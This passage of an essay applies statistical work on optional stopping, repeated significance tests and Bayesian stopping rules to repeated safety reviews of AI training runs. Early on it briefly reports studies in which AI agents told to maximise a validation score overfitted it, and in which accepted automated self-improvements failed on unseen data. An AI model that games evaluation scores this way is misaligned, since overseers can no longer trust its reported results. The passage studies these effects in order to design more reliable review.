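There are several explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who check only whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that competing models resemble one another, which leaves fewer chances to exploit quirks of a test. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, argue that successful methods can be described very briefly, so they cannot contain much information about a particular test. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets. Agents that were told only whether each model beat the best so far did as well as agents that saw full scores. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by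 any means, that score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

I think a safety review is closer to the bad case than these benchmarks are. ImageNet's test has 50,000 images and one main score, and researchers don't repair their models image by image. Safety engineers read the individual failures to find out what to repair, and they usually answer to several criteria at once. Allouah and Duchi show that the Ladder's protection can weaken with several criteria, because many more submissions can then count as the best at something. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. When the leaderboard revealed the detailed scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every criterion, in 95% of trials the attacker came first on the reused data but not on unseen data. When it revealed only new records in the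 overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

Automated development makes many more rounds of fixing possible. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a prediction system for 200 rounds, and used the same test each time to decide which changes to keep. Under one common scheme, 20.7% of the accepted changes did not improve the system on unseen data. Under their own method, the language model is told only which change, if any, passed the test, and later rounds require stronger evidence. This method accepted no false improvements in 30 runs at each of two test sizes.

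Sun and colleagues' method produced final systems about as good as those from a scheme that kept the best-scoring change each round, although that scheme had accepted 75 false improvements with the smaller test. A false improvement did little lasting harm there because another change could replace it in a later round. A company that has released a harmful model has no such later round. Sun and colleagues also note that new test data for every round would stop the system from adapting to one test, but the chance that at least one test would give a wrong result would still grow with the number of rounds.

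### When a second review is justified

A workable criterion is that, before holding another review, the company can say what the new review could show that the last one could not. It should also be willing to reopen a decision to go ahead for the same reason. A new testing team that is worth consulting after a no-go is also worth consulting after a go, if the training run has not started.

Rereading the same evidence rarely produces real news. The exception is finding a specific mistake, such as a miscalculated result or an overlooked document, that the committee would have had to correct whether it favored approval or refusal. Second thoughts about a refusal don't count, because members also have second thoughts about approvals, and those don't lead to a new review.

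New evidence about an unchanged system counts as real news if it avoids some of the old errors, but it must be considered together with the old evidence. If the first estimate was −0.8 and the second is equally reliable, the second must exceed +0.8 for the average to be positive. The decision therefore remains no-go after a mildly favourable second result, even though that result would have been enough on its own.

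If the company has altered the system, it needs a reason besides the retest to believe that the fix works, such as an understanding of what caused the failure or a side-by-side trial of the old and new versions. Drug manufacturers must similarly investigate a failed batch before they retest it. If the old system's estimate was −0.8 and the independent evidence suggests that the fix adds 0.5, the committee should start from −0.3 and adjust that estimate using the retest result. The retest should use questions that the engineers have not seen, and once they have seen the failures, the next retest needs new questions.

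## Optional stopping and repeated significance tests

A reviewer who averages new evidence with old avoids the memoryless reviewer's worst fault, but can still go wrong by checking the average too often. Statisticians know this problem from medical trials, in which researchers analyse the accumulated results several times before the trial ends.

Suppose a trial compares two equally good drugs. Patients on one drug will still do slightly better by chance. To run a *significance test*, a researcher calculates the *p-value*, which is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one she observed. By convention, she calls the result significant if the p-value is below 5%. Equivalently, she can divide the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance gap, and check whether the resulting *z-score* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When the drugs are equally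 good, one test in twenty still gives a significant result, which is called a *false positive* or type I error. This 5% rate holds if the researcher chooses the number of patients in advance and tests once, at the end.

Now suppose she tests after every batch of patients. If the result is significant, she stops and announces that one drug is better. If not, she recruits another batch and tests again, using all the patients so far. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*, because when she stops collecting data depends on the results so far, and they call each test a *look*. A false positive ends the process, as a go decision does in a risk review, while a correct negative result only leads to another look.

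Researchers still have good reasons to look at their data early. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides on clinical trials, describes a trial that tested whether the drug AZT stops pregnant women with HIV from passing the virus to their babies. The researchers had planned for 636 mothers and infants. After 363 births, 13 infants in the AZT group had the virus, against 40 in the placebo group. If AZT did nothing, a single test would show a gap this large about once in 18,000 trials. If the researchers had waited until the planned end to look, they would have kept giving women a placebo.

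### How quickly false positives accumulate

*Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates how repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive. The last column of the table shows the chance of at least one false positive when the looks are equally spaced, the results are normally distributed, and every look uses the 5% level. The figures for up to twenty looks come from the University of Washington slides, those for fifty and a hundred from *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003), and the one for a thousand from *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. The middle column shows the same chance for n independent tests, each on entirely new data, which is 1 − 0.95^n.

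| Tests or looks | Independent tests | Looks at accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 19.3% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 53.0% |

Later simulations agree closely. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports 20,000 simulated experiments on pupils, with a look after every ten pupils per group. 19.5% had given a false positive by the tenth look, and 37.6% by the hundredth. False positives also accumulate when the results aren't normally distributed. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated trials comparing patients' survival times and found a false positive rate of about 14% with five looks.

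False positives can accumulate more slowly when the data are coarse. Ludbrook also gives figures for experiments that record only which treatment did better in each pair of patients. A researcher who tests after every pair has a 5.5% chance of a false positive within ten pairs, compared with 19.4% if she measures the size of each difference. (The slides have 19.3% for the same case.) With so few pairs, hardly any result can be significant. Even if the first five pairs all favour the same treatment, the result isn't significant, because chance alone would produce it one time in sixteen, which is more than 5%.

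The two columns of the table differ because successive looks share data. Half of the patients at the second look were already included at the first, so a result that was not significant then will probably still not be significant. At the tenth look, nine tenths of the patients were already included at the ninth. If a researcher looks after s patients and again after t, the correlation between her two z-scores is √(s/t). That is 0.71 for the first and second looks and 0.95 for the ninth and tenth. The ninth and tenth looks are nearly the same test, so the tenth adds little risk of a false positive.

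The spacing of the looks therefore matters as well as their number. In an example from the University of Washington slides, a researcher looks after 10 observations and then after 10,000. The two tests share almost no data, so her chance of a false positive is close to the 9.75% for independent tests. At the other extreme, a researcher finishes her planned sample, finds no significant result and adds one more observation. *One optional observation inflates α by 100/√n per cent* (2007) gives a formula for this case. In a one-sided test with a planned sample of 100, the extra observation raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 5.4%.

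*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) objects to the usual way of counting these errors, arguing that only the tests behind a specific conclusion should count towards that conclusion's error rate. A researcher who planned five looks but draws her conclusion from three should then correct for three. This may be sensible for judging a single published claim, but a company that wants to know how often its review procedure will approve harmful training runs has to count every review that could have approved one. Bayesian statisticians object instead that the same data support the same conclusion, whatever made the researcher stop.

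### Why a false positive is certain in the end

The last column of the table rises more and more slowly, but it keeps rising toward 100%. Suppose the researcher looks after one batch, then after a thousand batches, then after a million, and so on. Nearly all the data are new each time, so the tests are almost independent, and each has about a 5% chance of a false positive. If she never runs out of patients, one of these tests will eventually come out significant. Extra looks in between can only make the first false positive come sooner.

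Each tenfold increase in the data therefore brings a new chance of a false positive. Of the trials with no false positive after ten looks, about 22% have one by the hundredth look, and of those with none after a hundred, about 25% have one by the thousandth.

The *law of the iterated logarithm* describes how far the z-score wanders. When the drugs are equally good, the z-score after n observations keeps returning, without end, to the neighbourhood of

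√(2 ln ln n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This expression grows without limit, so the z-score will eventually exceed any fixed threshold, however strict. Herbert Robbins pointed out the consequence in 1952: an experimenter who may stop whenever he likes can be sure of rejecting a true hypothesis at any significance level he chooses. William Feller had already suggested in 1940 that some striking results in card-guessing experiments on extrasensory perception might have arisen because the experimenters stopped at a favourable moment.

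But the logarithm of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. The expression reaches 1.96 after about 920 observations and doesn't reach 3 until about 10^39. Nobody will ever run a trial long enough for the certainty to matter, so the risk at realistic lengths is more useful to know. In *Always Valid Inference* (2015), Johari and colleagues simulated trials of up to 10,000 observations, testing after every observation. By the 10,000th, the false-positive rate was more than double the intended rate, even when the experimenter also waited until the test's power, calculated from the effect observed so far, looked adequate.

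### From significance tests to go decisions

A harmful step corresponds to a drug that doesn't work, and approving the step corresponds to the significant result that ends the trial. The column for independent tests applies to the memoryless reviewer, who discards old evidence. Her procedure is worse than optional stopping, which already has a bad name in science. If a step is bad enough to have only a 5% chance of approval in a single review, she has a 40.1% chance of approving it within ten reviews, while a researcher who peeks ten times at a useless drug has a 19.3% chance of a false positive.

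The parallel fails when the reviewer keeps a running average. A useless drug has an effect of exactly zero, while a harmful step has a true value below zero. As reviews accumulate, their fresh errors partly cancel and the average settles towards the true value, away from the bar. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the errors in n reviews add up to at most roughly √(2n ln ln n), while the harm adds up to n|V*|, where |V*| is the size of the true value. The total harm eventually exceeds the total error, so someone who reviews the step for ever might never approve it.

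Suppose that a reviewer averages all her estimates so far and chooses go the first time this average is above 0. If the errors are fresh and normal with standard deviation 1, the chance that she ever approves a harmful step is

P(mistaken go, ever) = 1 − exp(−Σ Φ(−√k·|V*|)/k)

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The average of k errors has standard deviation 1/√k, so Φ(−√k·|V*|) is the probability that the average of the first k estimates is above 0. Adding these probabilities would count many mistakes more than once, since an average that is above 0 after five reviews may well have been above 0 after four. Erik Sparre Andersen's work on random walks in the 1950s gives the exact correction. The chance that she never approves the step is exp(−S), where S is the sum over all k of the k-th probability divided by k. For V* = −1, the first four terms of S are 0.159, 0.039, 0.014 and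 0.006, and the whole sum is 0.222. The chance that she never approves the step is therefore 80.1%, and the chance that she approves it by mistake is 19.9%.

| True value | One review | Memoryless, twelve reviews | Running average, twelve reviews | Running average, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 46.0% | 99.9% | 77.2% | 86.7% |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 98.8% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 87.4% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
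| −2 | 2.3% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

With no limit on the number of reviews, the memoryless reviewer approves all four of these steps with certainty.

Averaging across reviews removes nearly all the danger of repeating them. In the twelve-review example, 15.9 of the 19.9 percentage points come from the first review, when the committee has no earlier estimates to average. The second review adds 2.7 points, the third adds 0.8, and all the reviews from the sixth onwards add about 0.1 in total. A committee that averages therefore gains almost nothing from meeting less often, unlike a memoryless one, and can keep reviewing a refused step every week.

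Averaging also keeps most of the benefit of repeated reviews. A reviewer who averages will eventually approve any good step, because the average settles on a value above the bar. For a step worth +1, the chance that she still hasn't approved it is 5.2% after two reviews and 0.4% after five. The memoryless reviewer approves good steps only a little sooner.

The remaining 19.9% comes from letting the reviewer stop early, since a single decision based on the average of all twelve reviews has only a 0.03% chance of being a mistaken go. Most of her mistakes happen when the first estimate is too high and she acts on it, so she never makes the eleven later estimates that would have corrected it. Remembering earlier estimates does not help with this, but a stricter threshold for the early reviews would.

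Remembering helps least with steps that are only slightly harmful. A step worth −0.1 gets through 86.7% of the time, because the average stays close to the bar for a long time and a little luck is enough to push it over. But a mistake of that size does little harm. The average loss, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm, is 0.09 for this step, 0.24 for a step worth −0.5, 0.20 for one worth −1 and 0.05 for one worth −2, so it is largest for moderately harmful steps. For the memoryless reviewer with no limit, the average loss equals the whole harm of the step, so it is largest for the worst steps.

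These figures assume that the reviews share none of their error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 between reviews, the average settles on the true value plus the shared error. For a step worth −1, this sum has a 7.9% chance of being above 0, in which case the reviewer will eventually approve the step even if she remembers every earlier review. Her total chance of ever wrongly approving it rises from 19.9% to about 23%, still far below the memoryless reviewer's 57.1% over twelve reviews.

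A committee can average its past estimates only if it recorded them in comparable terms. Minutes that list eleven refusals but not how unfavourable each estimate was are not enough. Few committees record comparable estimates when the evidence is a mixture of test results and expert opinion. A committee without them still has the count of its past refusals.

### Trials that stop early

Doctors were still checking trial results repeatedly, often with no agreed stopping rule, long after statisticians had worked out the risk of doing so. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) describes a survey of cancer trials registered between 1972 and 1975. Investigators replied for 40 trials, and in 33 of them they had analysed the results while the trial was in progress, most commonly every four to six months. Of the 38 trials for which they answered a question about stopping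 rules, 22 had none and six used repeated significance tests.

Pocock also reconstructs what five looks at a real lymphoma trial would have shown. The table gives the share of patients whose tumours shrank under a two-drug treatment and under the same treatment plus a third drug.

| Look | Two drugs | Three drugs |
|---|---|---|
| January 1973 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| July 1973 | 11 of 27 (41%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
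| November 1973 | 18 of 40 (45%) | 17 of 36 (47%) |
| April 1974 | 18 of 54 (33%) | 24 of 48 (50%) |
| October 1974 | 23 of 67 (34%) | 31 of 59 (53%) |

The difference nearly vanished at the third look and then returned. At the fifth look, it was significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of about 3.9%. Someone who saw only that analysis would put the risk of a false positive at 5%, but a researcher who was ready to stop at any of the five looks had a risk of about 14%. Pocock called the third drug's apparent benefit interesting but inconclusive.

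Early stopping also inflates estimates of real effects. A trial is most likely to cross the threshold when chance has made the treatment look better than it is, and the researcher then reports the effect measured at that point. *SNOOP* (2006), which presents a teaching program that simulates peeking, notes that premature testing inflates effect sizes when a real effect exists. The estimates on which the committee bases its approvals are too high for the same reason.

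Bassler, Briel and colleagues measured this in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010). They compared 91 trials that had stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 trials that had addressed the same 63 questions and had not stopped early. The relative risk is the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it, so a lower number means a larger benefit. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others. If full-length trials showed a treatment reducing deaths from 10 in 100 patients to 8, trials that stopped early would typically show a reduction to 5.7. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the full-length trials did not show a significant benefit.

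This comparison probably overstates the distortion somewhat. Some trials run to the end because luck did not favour the treatment early on, so their average estimated benefit may be too low. But the gap was largest among truncated trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, as expected if luck were responsible. The gap was no smaller in trials that had a formal stopping rule. Such a rule can limit how often a useless treatment is declared effective, but the trials that stop under it will still tend to exaggerate the benefit.

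Early results can also be right. Skovlund reanalysed a completed trial of the drug tamoxifen in 350 breast cancer patients as if the researchers had looked after four, seven and ten years. After four years, 22 of 140 patients on tamoxifen had relapsed, compared with 34 of 126 without it. The p-value was 1.1%, and the later data confirmed the benefit. Stopping early would have been correct, but the researchers would have learned much less about how long the benefit lasted.

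Gluud and Thorlund (2025) report in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* that in 1998 American and European regulators endorsed planned corrections for repeated looks at trial data. The problem has since reappeared in medical reviews that pool the results of many trials. Reviewers update the pooled result as new trials come in, and often test it each time without correction. Each update looks like ordinary diligence, and the reviewer who makes it may not know how many came before.

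### Peeking on websites and in laboratories

Online companies run a very large number of simpler experiments called *A/B tests*, in which a website shows some visitors the current version of a page and others a new one, then compares what they do. Results arrive continuously, so checking them takes no extra effort. In *Early Stopping Based on Repeated Significance*, Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), who work at Yahoo, discuss a two-week test with daily checks. Fourteen equally spaced looks at the 5% level would give a false-positive rate between 19.3%, the rate for ten looks, and 24.8%, the rate for twenty. Bax et al. also say that many analysts already wait for a result to hold at several checks before acting on it, which gives some protection.

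It is harder to establish whether experimenters really stop because they see the result they want, since a test might end on that day for other reasons. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues studied this in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2018), using 2,101 commercial experiments from a platform where customers could follow their results daily. They compared experiments just below a confidence threshold with those just above it, which should otherwise be much alike, and estimated that well over half of experimenters stopped when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among the experiments affected, this raised the share of discoveries that were false from about a third to about 40%. The increase is modest because most of the false discoveries would have occurred without any peeking. Most of the changes tested had no effect, and many of those pass a test at 90% confidence even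 when the experimenter looks only once.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 academic psychologists for *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). About 56% admitted that they had decided whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant, as did 58% of a group given an added incentive to answer honestly. Fewer admitted that they had stopped earlier than planned because they had found the result they were looking for: 16% without the added incentive and 23% with it. These are shares of people who had ever done it, so they don't show how many published results were affected.

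The two practices create much the same risk, but psychologists admitted to the first far more often. Collecting more data after a disappointing result feels conscientious, and so does reviewing a refused training run again. Ludbrook reports that laboratory scientists were similarly unaware of the problem and were surprised when he criticised them for repeated testing.

Peeking does the least harm when the truth is far from the threshold. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that ask a language model the same question up to 40 times and take the most common answer. To save computation, an existing method called Adaptive Consistency stops as soon as one answer seems clearly ahead. It does not correct for the repeated checks, and Lee and colleagues warn that this risks more false positives. But in their comparison, the method matched the accuracy of always collecting 40 answers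 in four cases out of five and fell one percentage point short in the other, while generating 48% to 83% less text. One answer was usually so far ahead that stopping early did not change the result.

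## Whether the stopping rule matters if all the evidence is weighed

A reviewer who approves a step as soon as the average of her estimates rises above 0 still approves a step worth −1 about one time in five. A Bayesian statistician would say that she is using the right evidence but setting her threshold for approval too low. An average just above 0 after one review is only weak evidence that the step is good, and she should wait until the whole record makes her confident.

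*Bayesian updating* is a method for working out how confident to be. The reviewer starts with a *prior*, the probability she gives to the step being good before she sees any evidence, and writes it as odds. She then multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the step were good than if it were harmful:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

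Suppose every step is worth either +1 or −1 and both are equally common, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, an estimate x is e^(2x) times as probable from a good step as from a harmful one. An estimate of +0.5 gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7, which makes the reviewer 73% confident that the step is good.

If the errors are independent from one review to the next, the reviews' likelihood ratios multiply. When a step worth −1 first gets a favourable estimate in the twelfth month, the twelve estimates add up to about −13.6 on average. The odds that the step is good are then e^(−27.3), or about 1 to 700 billion. A committee that updated on all twelve reviews would not approve the step, however good the twelfth looked on its own.

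This calculation uses the estimates but not the reason the reviews stopped. Edwards, Lindman and Savage defended this omission in a 1963 paper on Bayesian methods for psychologists. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics who disagrees with them, quotes the central passage in *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013). In that passage, Edwards and his co-authors consider a researcher who collects data until the results meet a criterion they are sure to meet eventually. According to them, her data mean exactly what they would have meant if she had planned that number of observations from the start.

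The probability of a complete record is the probability of the estimates in it, multiplied by the probability that the reviewer would stop there after seeing them. Whether she stops depends on what she has seen, not on the step's unknown true value, so the second probability is the same whether the step is good or harmful, and it cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

Other statistical methods do take the plan into account. Suppose an inspector examines 100 parts and finds six faulty. If she had planned to examine 100 parts, the unbiased estimate of the fault rate is 6/100. If she had planned to stop at the sixth faulty part, and that was the hundredth she examined, the unbiased estimate is 5/99. The second figure comes from a discussion among statisticians, first published in 1962 and reproduced in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (2021). The likelihood ratio is the same under both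 plans. Her result is about 3.3 times as probable at a fault rate of 6% as at 3%.

### How far persistence can get a reviewer

Even if the stopping rule doesn't affect what the data mean, a developer might hope to exploit it by repeating reviews until the record looks good enough. This largely fails if the reviewer remembers all the evidence.

Suppose the step is harmful. Write g(x) for the probability density of an estimate x if the step is good, and h(x) for its density if the step is harmful. Each review multiplies the likelihood ratio by g(x)/h(x). Since the step is in fact harmful, the estimates follow h, and the average of this factor is

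∫ (g(x)/h(x)) × h(x) dx = ∫ g(x) dx = 1

In the example, 84% of reviews of a harmful step lower the likelihood ratio. The others raise it, sometimes by a lot, and on average a review multiplies the ratio by exactly 1.

The likelihood ratio therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar, makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt. No system of betting or quitting can give her more than one dollar on average. Suppose she plans to quit when she has k dollars, and let P be the chance that she ever gets there. Her average wealth is then at least k × P, so P cannot be more than 1/k. This is Ville's inequality, after the French mathematician Jean Ville:

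P(the likelihood ratio ever reaches k, if the step is harmful) ≤ 1/k

A reviewer who starts at 50% and requires 95% confidence needs odds of 19 to 1, so k is 19. Her chance of ever approving the harmful step is at most 1/19, or 5.3%, however many reviews she holds. This limit depends on her starting probability and the confidence she requires.

| Prior probability that the step is good | Most risk of a mistaken go, 95% required | Most risk of a mistaken go, 99% required |
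|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 21.1% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 47.4% | 9.1% |

An optimistic reviewer gets much less protection, because she needs little evidence to reach 95%. Her high error rate on harmful steps does limited damage if she is right that only one step in ten is harmful. But if her optimism is unfounded, in the worst case she will approve nearly half of the harmful steps while believing she is being careful.

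The actual risk is usually below the limit, because the estimate that takes her over the threshold tends to take her well past it. For a step worth −1, a reviewer who starts at 50% confidence and requires 95% has about a 1.7% chance of ever approving it, compared with 87.4% over twelve reviews for the memoryless committee. She is slower to approve a step worth +1, taking between two and three reviews on average, compared with the committee's 1.19.

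This is a strong reply to the argument from the curse. The memoryless committee has to limit how often it meets, but this reviewer can review the risk every day. Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove (2019), in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, show the same thing with data in which there is no effect. As the sample grows, the evidence for no effect gets stronger, and a researcher who hopes it will come to favour an effect "is likely to wait in vain".

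### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

Ville's inequality concerns steps that really are harmful. In 1996, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked more broadly whether an investigator can design an experiment that is certain to raise her own confidence in a hypothesis. They called this reasoning to a foregone conclusion and proved that it is impossible under fairly general conditions.

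A coherent reviewer's confidence that a step is good must, on average, be the same after the evidence as before it. If she were sure that the next twelve reviews would leave her at 95%, she should be at 95% already. If she starts at 50% and has probability P of ever reaching 95%, then 0.95 × P cannot exceed 0.50, so P is at most 52.6%. About 50 of those 52.6 percentage points can come from good steps, which should reach 95%.

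Kadane and his co-authors also considered an onlooker who accepts the investigator's model of the data but has a different prior. A regulator is often in this position. Suppose the developer starts out 90% confident that the step is good and stops on reaching 95%. Getting there takes a likelihood ratio of only 2.1. A regulator who started at 50% and has read the same reviews is then 68% confident. Both have updated correctly, and the developer's procedure misleads neither of them, but the regulator may reasonably want more evidence.

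The theorem assumes that probability is *countably additive*, which means that the probability of a set of separate possibilities equals the sum of their individual probabilities, even when there are infinitely many of them. Statisticians sometimes use *improper* priors, which violate this assumption because the weights they give to the possible values add up to infinity. Such priors are convenient and often harmless, but they can produce foregone conclusions. One example is a prior under which every value is e times as plausible as the value one unit below it, without end. Before a review, the reviewer knows that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Afterwards, whatever the estimate is, she is 84% confident that it was too low. She could have predicted this change of mind before she saw any evidence. A company that always finds reasons to think that its latest result understates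 the step's value is behaving as if it held this prior, though nobody would choose it on purpose for a risk review.

### Why error rates still matter

Peter Armitage, who later calculated how false positives accumulate with repeated looks at the data, agreed in the discussion in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule. But he counted this against Bayesian methods, whereas Savage and others counted it in their favour. He thought a method of inference should account for an investigator deliberately stopping once the results have moved far enough from the hypothesis under test.

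Mayo, who calls herself an error statistician, develops this objection. She judges evidence partly by how often the method that produced it would mislead. A persistent experimenter is more likely than a patient one to get evidence against a true hypothesis, so Mayo considers the same numbers weaker evidence when they come from the persistent one.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A committee that has twelve reports wants to know what they show about this step, while a company writing its review policy has no reports yet and wants to know how often the policy will approve something harmful. Error rates are relevant to the policy, and a Bayesian can calculate them too. The 5.3% limit is itself an error rate of the kind that Mayo asks for. The disagreement matters in practice when the reviewer's prior or her model of the data is wrong. She can then report 95% confidence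 at the end of a procedure that approves harmful steps far more than 5.3% of the time, and she can't tell this from her posterior.

### Priors chosen for convenience

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, tested how much depends on the prior. They first repeated a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, which had seemed to show that Bayesians need not worry about optional stopping. In half of the simulated experiments there was no effect, and in the other half the computer drew an effect at random from the same prior that the analysis used. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or after 25 observations. The reported odds were accurate. Among experiments that reported odds of 10 to 1 for a hypothesis, it was true about ten times as often as it was false.

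They then changed where the effects came from. In one version, a fertiliser raised the average height of wheat from 100 to 130 centimetres every time, while the analysis kept a prior that many psychologists use by default. With a fixed number of observations, the reported odds were only somewhat off. With optional stopping, the reported odds were well above the true ones in experiments that stopped early. A researcher who stops at a favourable moment relies more on her prior, so a flaw in it distorts the odds more.

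Hardly anyone believes these default priors literally. The prior in the wheat example, applied to a type of corn that normally grows to two metres, implies a chance of more than one in twenty that the new fertiliser will add six metres or more. De Heide and Grünwald also asked several Bayesians who use another default prior, for the bias of a coin, whether they would accept a small bet that looks profitable under it, and most declined. The guarantee against being misled on average holds only for people who would take such bets. A company could ask its directors whether they would accept a bet that looks profitable under the prior in a risk review.

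Ville's inequality applies in full when "harmful" means one specific value, such as −1. Real steps can be harmful to any degree, so the reviewer's prior spreads its weight over many negative values. The inequality then limits the average risk over those values, weighted by the prior, but the risk for a particular value can be much higher.

*Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (Kazin, 2026) describes a coin-flipping simulation by the psychologist John Kruschke that shows both effects. Kruschke generated 1,000 sequences of up to 1,500 flips and tested after every flip whether the coin was fair. His test used the *Bayes factor*, which is the ratio of two hypotheses' likelihoods, with the likelihood averaged over the prior when a hypothesis covers many values. He stopped each sequence when the Bayes factor reached 3 in either direction.

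| Coin | Wrong verdict | Bayes factor of 3 | Limit from Ville's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | "Biased" | just over 20% | 33% |
| 65% heads | "Fair" | about 40% | 33%, but only on average over all biases |

With the fair coin, the share of sequences that produced a false alarm levelled off at just over 20% for Bayes factors but kept rising towards 100% for repeated significance tests. Kazin ran the significance tests himself on 200 sequences of up to 30,000 flips, and false alarms were still accumulating at the end. A rate of 20% is poor, but the threshold was a Bayes factor of 3, which corresponds to only 75% confidence for someone who starts at 50%. A stricter threshold would have lowered the rate.

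The biased coin is closer to a risk review. If "fair" means a system has no fault and "biased" means it has a fault of unknown size, a wrong verdict of "fair" is a mistaken decision to go ahead. This happened in about 40% of sequences, more than the one third that Ville's inequality would allow for a single specific bias. Kruschke's prior gave equal weight to every bias from no heads to all heads. A coin that lands heads 65% of the time is nearer to fair than most of the coins it covered, so it was easier to mistake for fair.

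The same problem affects the reviewer who assumes that every step is worth either +1 or −1. If she requires 95% confidence, she has a 1.7% chance of ever approving a step worth −1. The chance rises to about 13% for a step worth −0.5 and about 66% for one worth −0.1, far above the error rate she expects. These milder steps do less harm, so her average loss stays below 0.07 in all three cases.

Kazin proposes giving no verdict until the estimate is precise enough, however clear the result looks before then. In 5,000 sequences of fair coin flips, this rule produced no false alarms, compared with 6.3% for a similar rule without the precision requirement. But it allowed no verdict until about 600 flips. Software tests can often supply that much data, but a committee that meets monthly has to decide with far less.

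Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, hopes that statisticians will one day list, with every analysis, the conclusions it can safely support. He notes that some tests stay reliable under optional stopping and others, including some Bayesian ones, do not. A risk review could likewise state its error rate for a single use and for repeated use.

### A director who sees one report

Suppose a new director joins the company after the twelfth review. The company shows her only the report from that review, in which the step's estimated value is +0.53, the average estimate among approving reviews of a step worth −1. She knows that steps are worth either +1 or −1, and she starts out giving each a 50% chance. How confident she should now be that the step is worth +1 depends on what else she knows.

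| What the director knows | Probability that the step is good |
|---|---|
| The latest report, which she takes to be the only one | 74% |
| The latest report, and that the company repeats reviews until one is favourable | 35% |
| The latest report, and that there were eleven refusals before it | about 1 in 30 million |
| All twelve estimates | about 1 in 700 billion |

The last two figures would be much less extreme if the reviews shared some of their error.

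In the second row, the stopping rule matters to a Bayesian. If the company repeats its reviews until one is favourable, good and harmful steps both end with a favourable report, so the director learns nothing from the fact that there is one. She can learn only from the size of the estimate, and a narrow pass is more typical of a harmful step. Edwards, Lindman and Savage were writing about researchers who have all the data. Someone who has only a selection needs to know how it was made, which here means knowing the stopping rule.

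An error statistician would also tell the director to ask for the earlier reviews, because the risk of mistakenly approving a step depends on how many chances there were to approve it. A single review approves a step worth −1 only 15.9% of the time, but that is the wrong figure for the risk if there were twelve chances. Once she has the earlier reviews and a sound model of their errors, the disagreement about stopping rules hardly affects her decision.

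### How the protection fails

The reviewer's model can be wrong in ways that a complete record does not correct. Kazin repeats Kruschke's observation that researchers often underestimate the noise in their measurements. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the reviewer believes it is 1. She still multiplies her odds by e^(2x) after each estimate, but for a step worth −1 this factor now averages about 400 instead of 1, because she gives far too much weight to the occasional very high estimate. Ville's inequality therefore no longer applies, and her chance of ever reaching 95% confidence in the harmful step rises from 1.7% to about 25%.

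She can catch this mistake by comparing the spread of her estimates with the spread she assumed, but the comparison has to allow for the stopping rule. If reviews stop at the first high estimate, the record will always end with one. Gelman (2014), answering a question about drug trials that end early, says that the stopping rule enters Bayesian analysis in both inference and model checking.

Shared error is harder to catch because it doesn't affect the spread. Suppose half of the variance is shared, but the reviewer treats all of it as fresh in each review. In 7.9% of cases, the shared error outweighs the harm of a step worth −1. Her confidence then rises towards 100% as the reviews continue, and she will eventually approve the step whatever threshold she has set. With a 95% threshold, her overall chance of ever approving it is about 11%. Raising the threshold to 99.9% would reduce that chance,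 but not below 7.9%.

Forgetting earlier reviews does the most damage in the long run. Suppose the reviewer has a perfect model and requires 95% confidence to approve a step, but resets to 50% before each review. A single review then approves a step worth −1 only 0.7% of the time. The chance of at least one approval rises to 7.8% over twelve monthly reviews and 30% over a year of weekly ones. If the reviews never stop, it approaches 100% even with a stricter threshold, which only delays the mistake.

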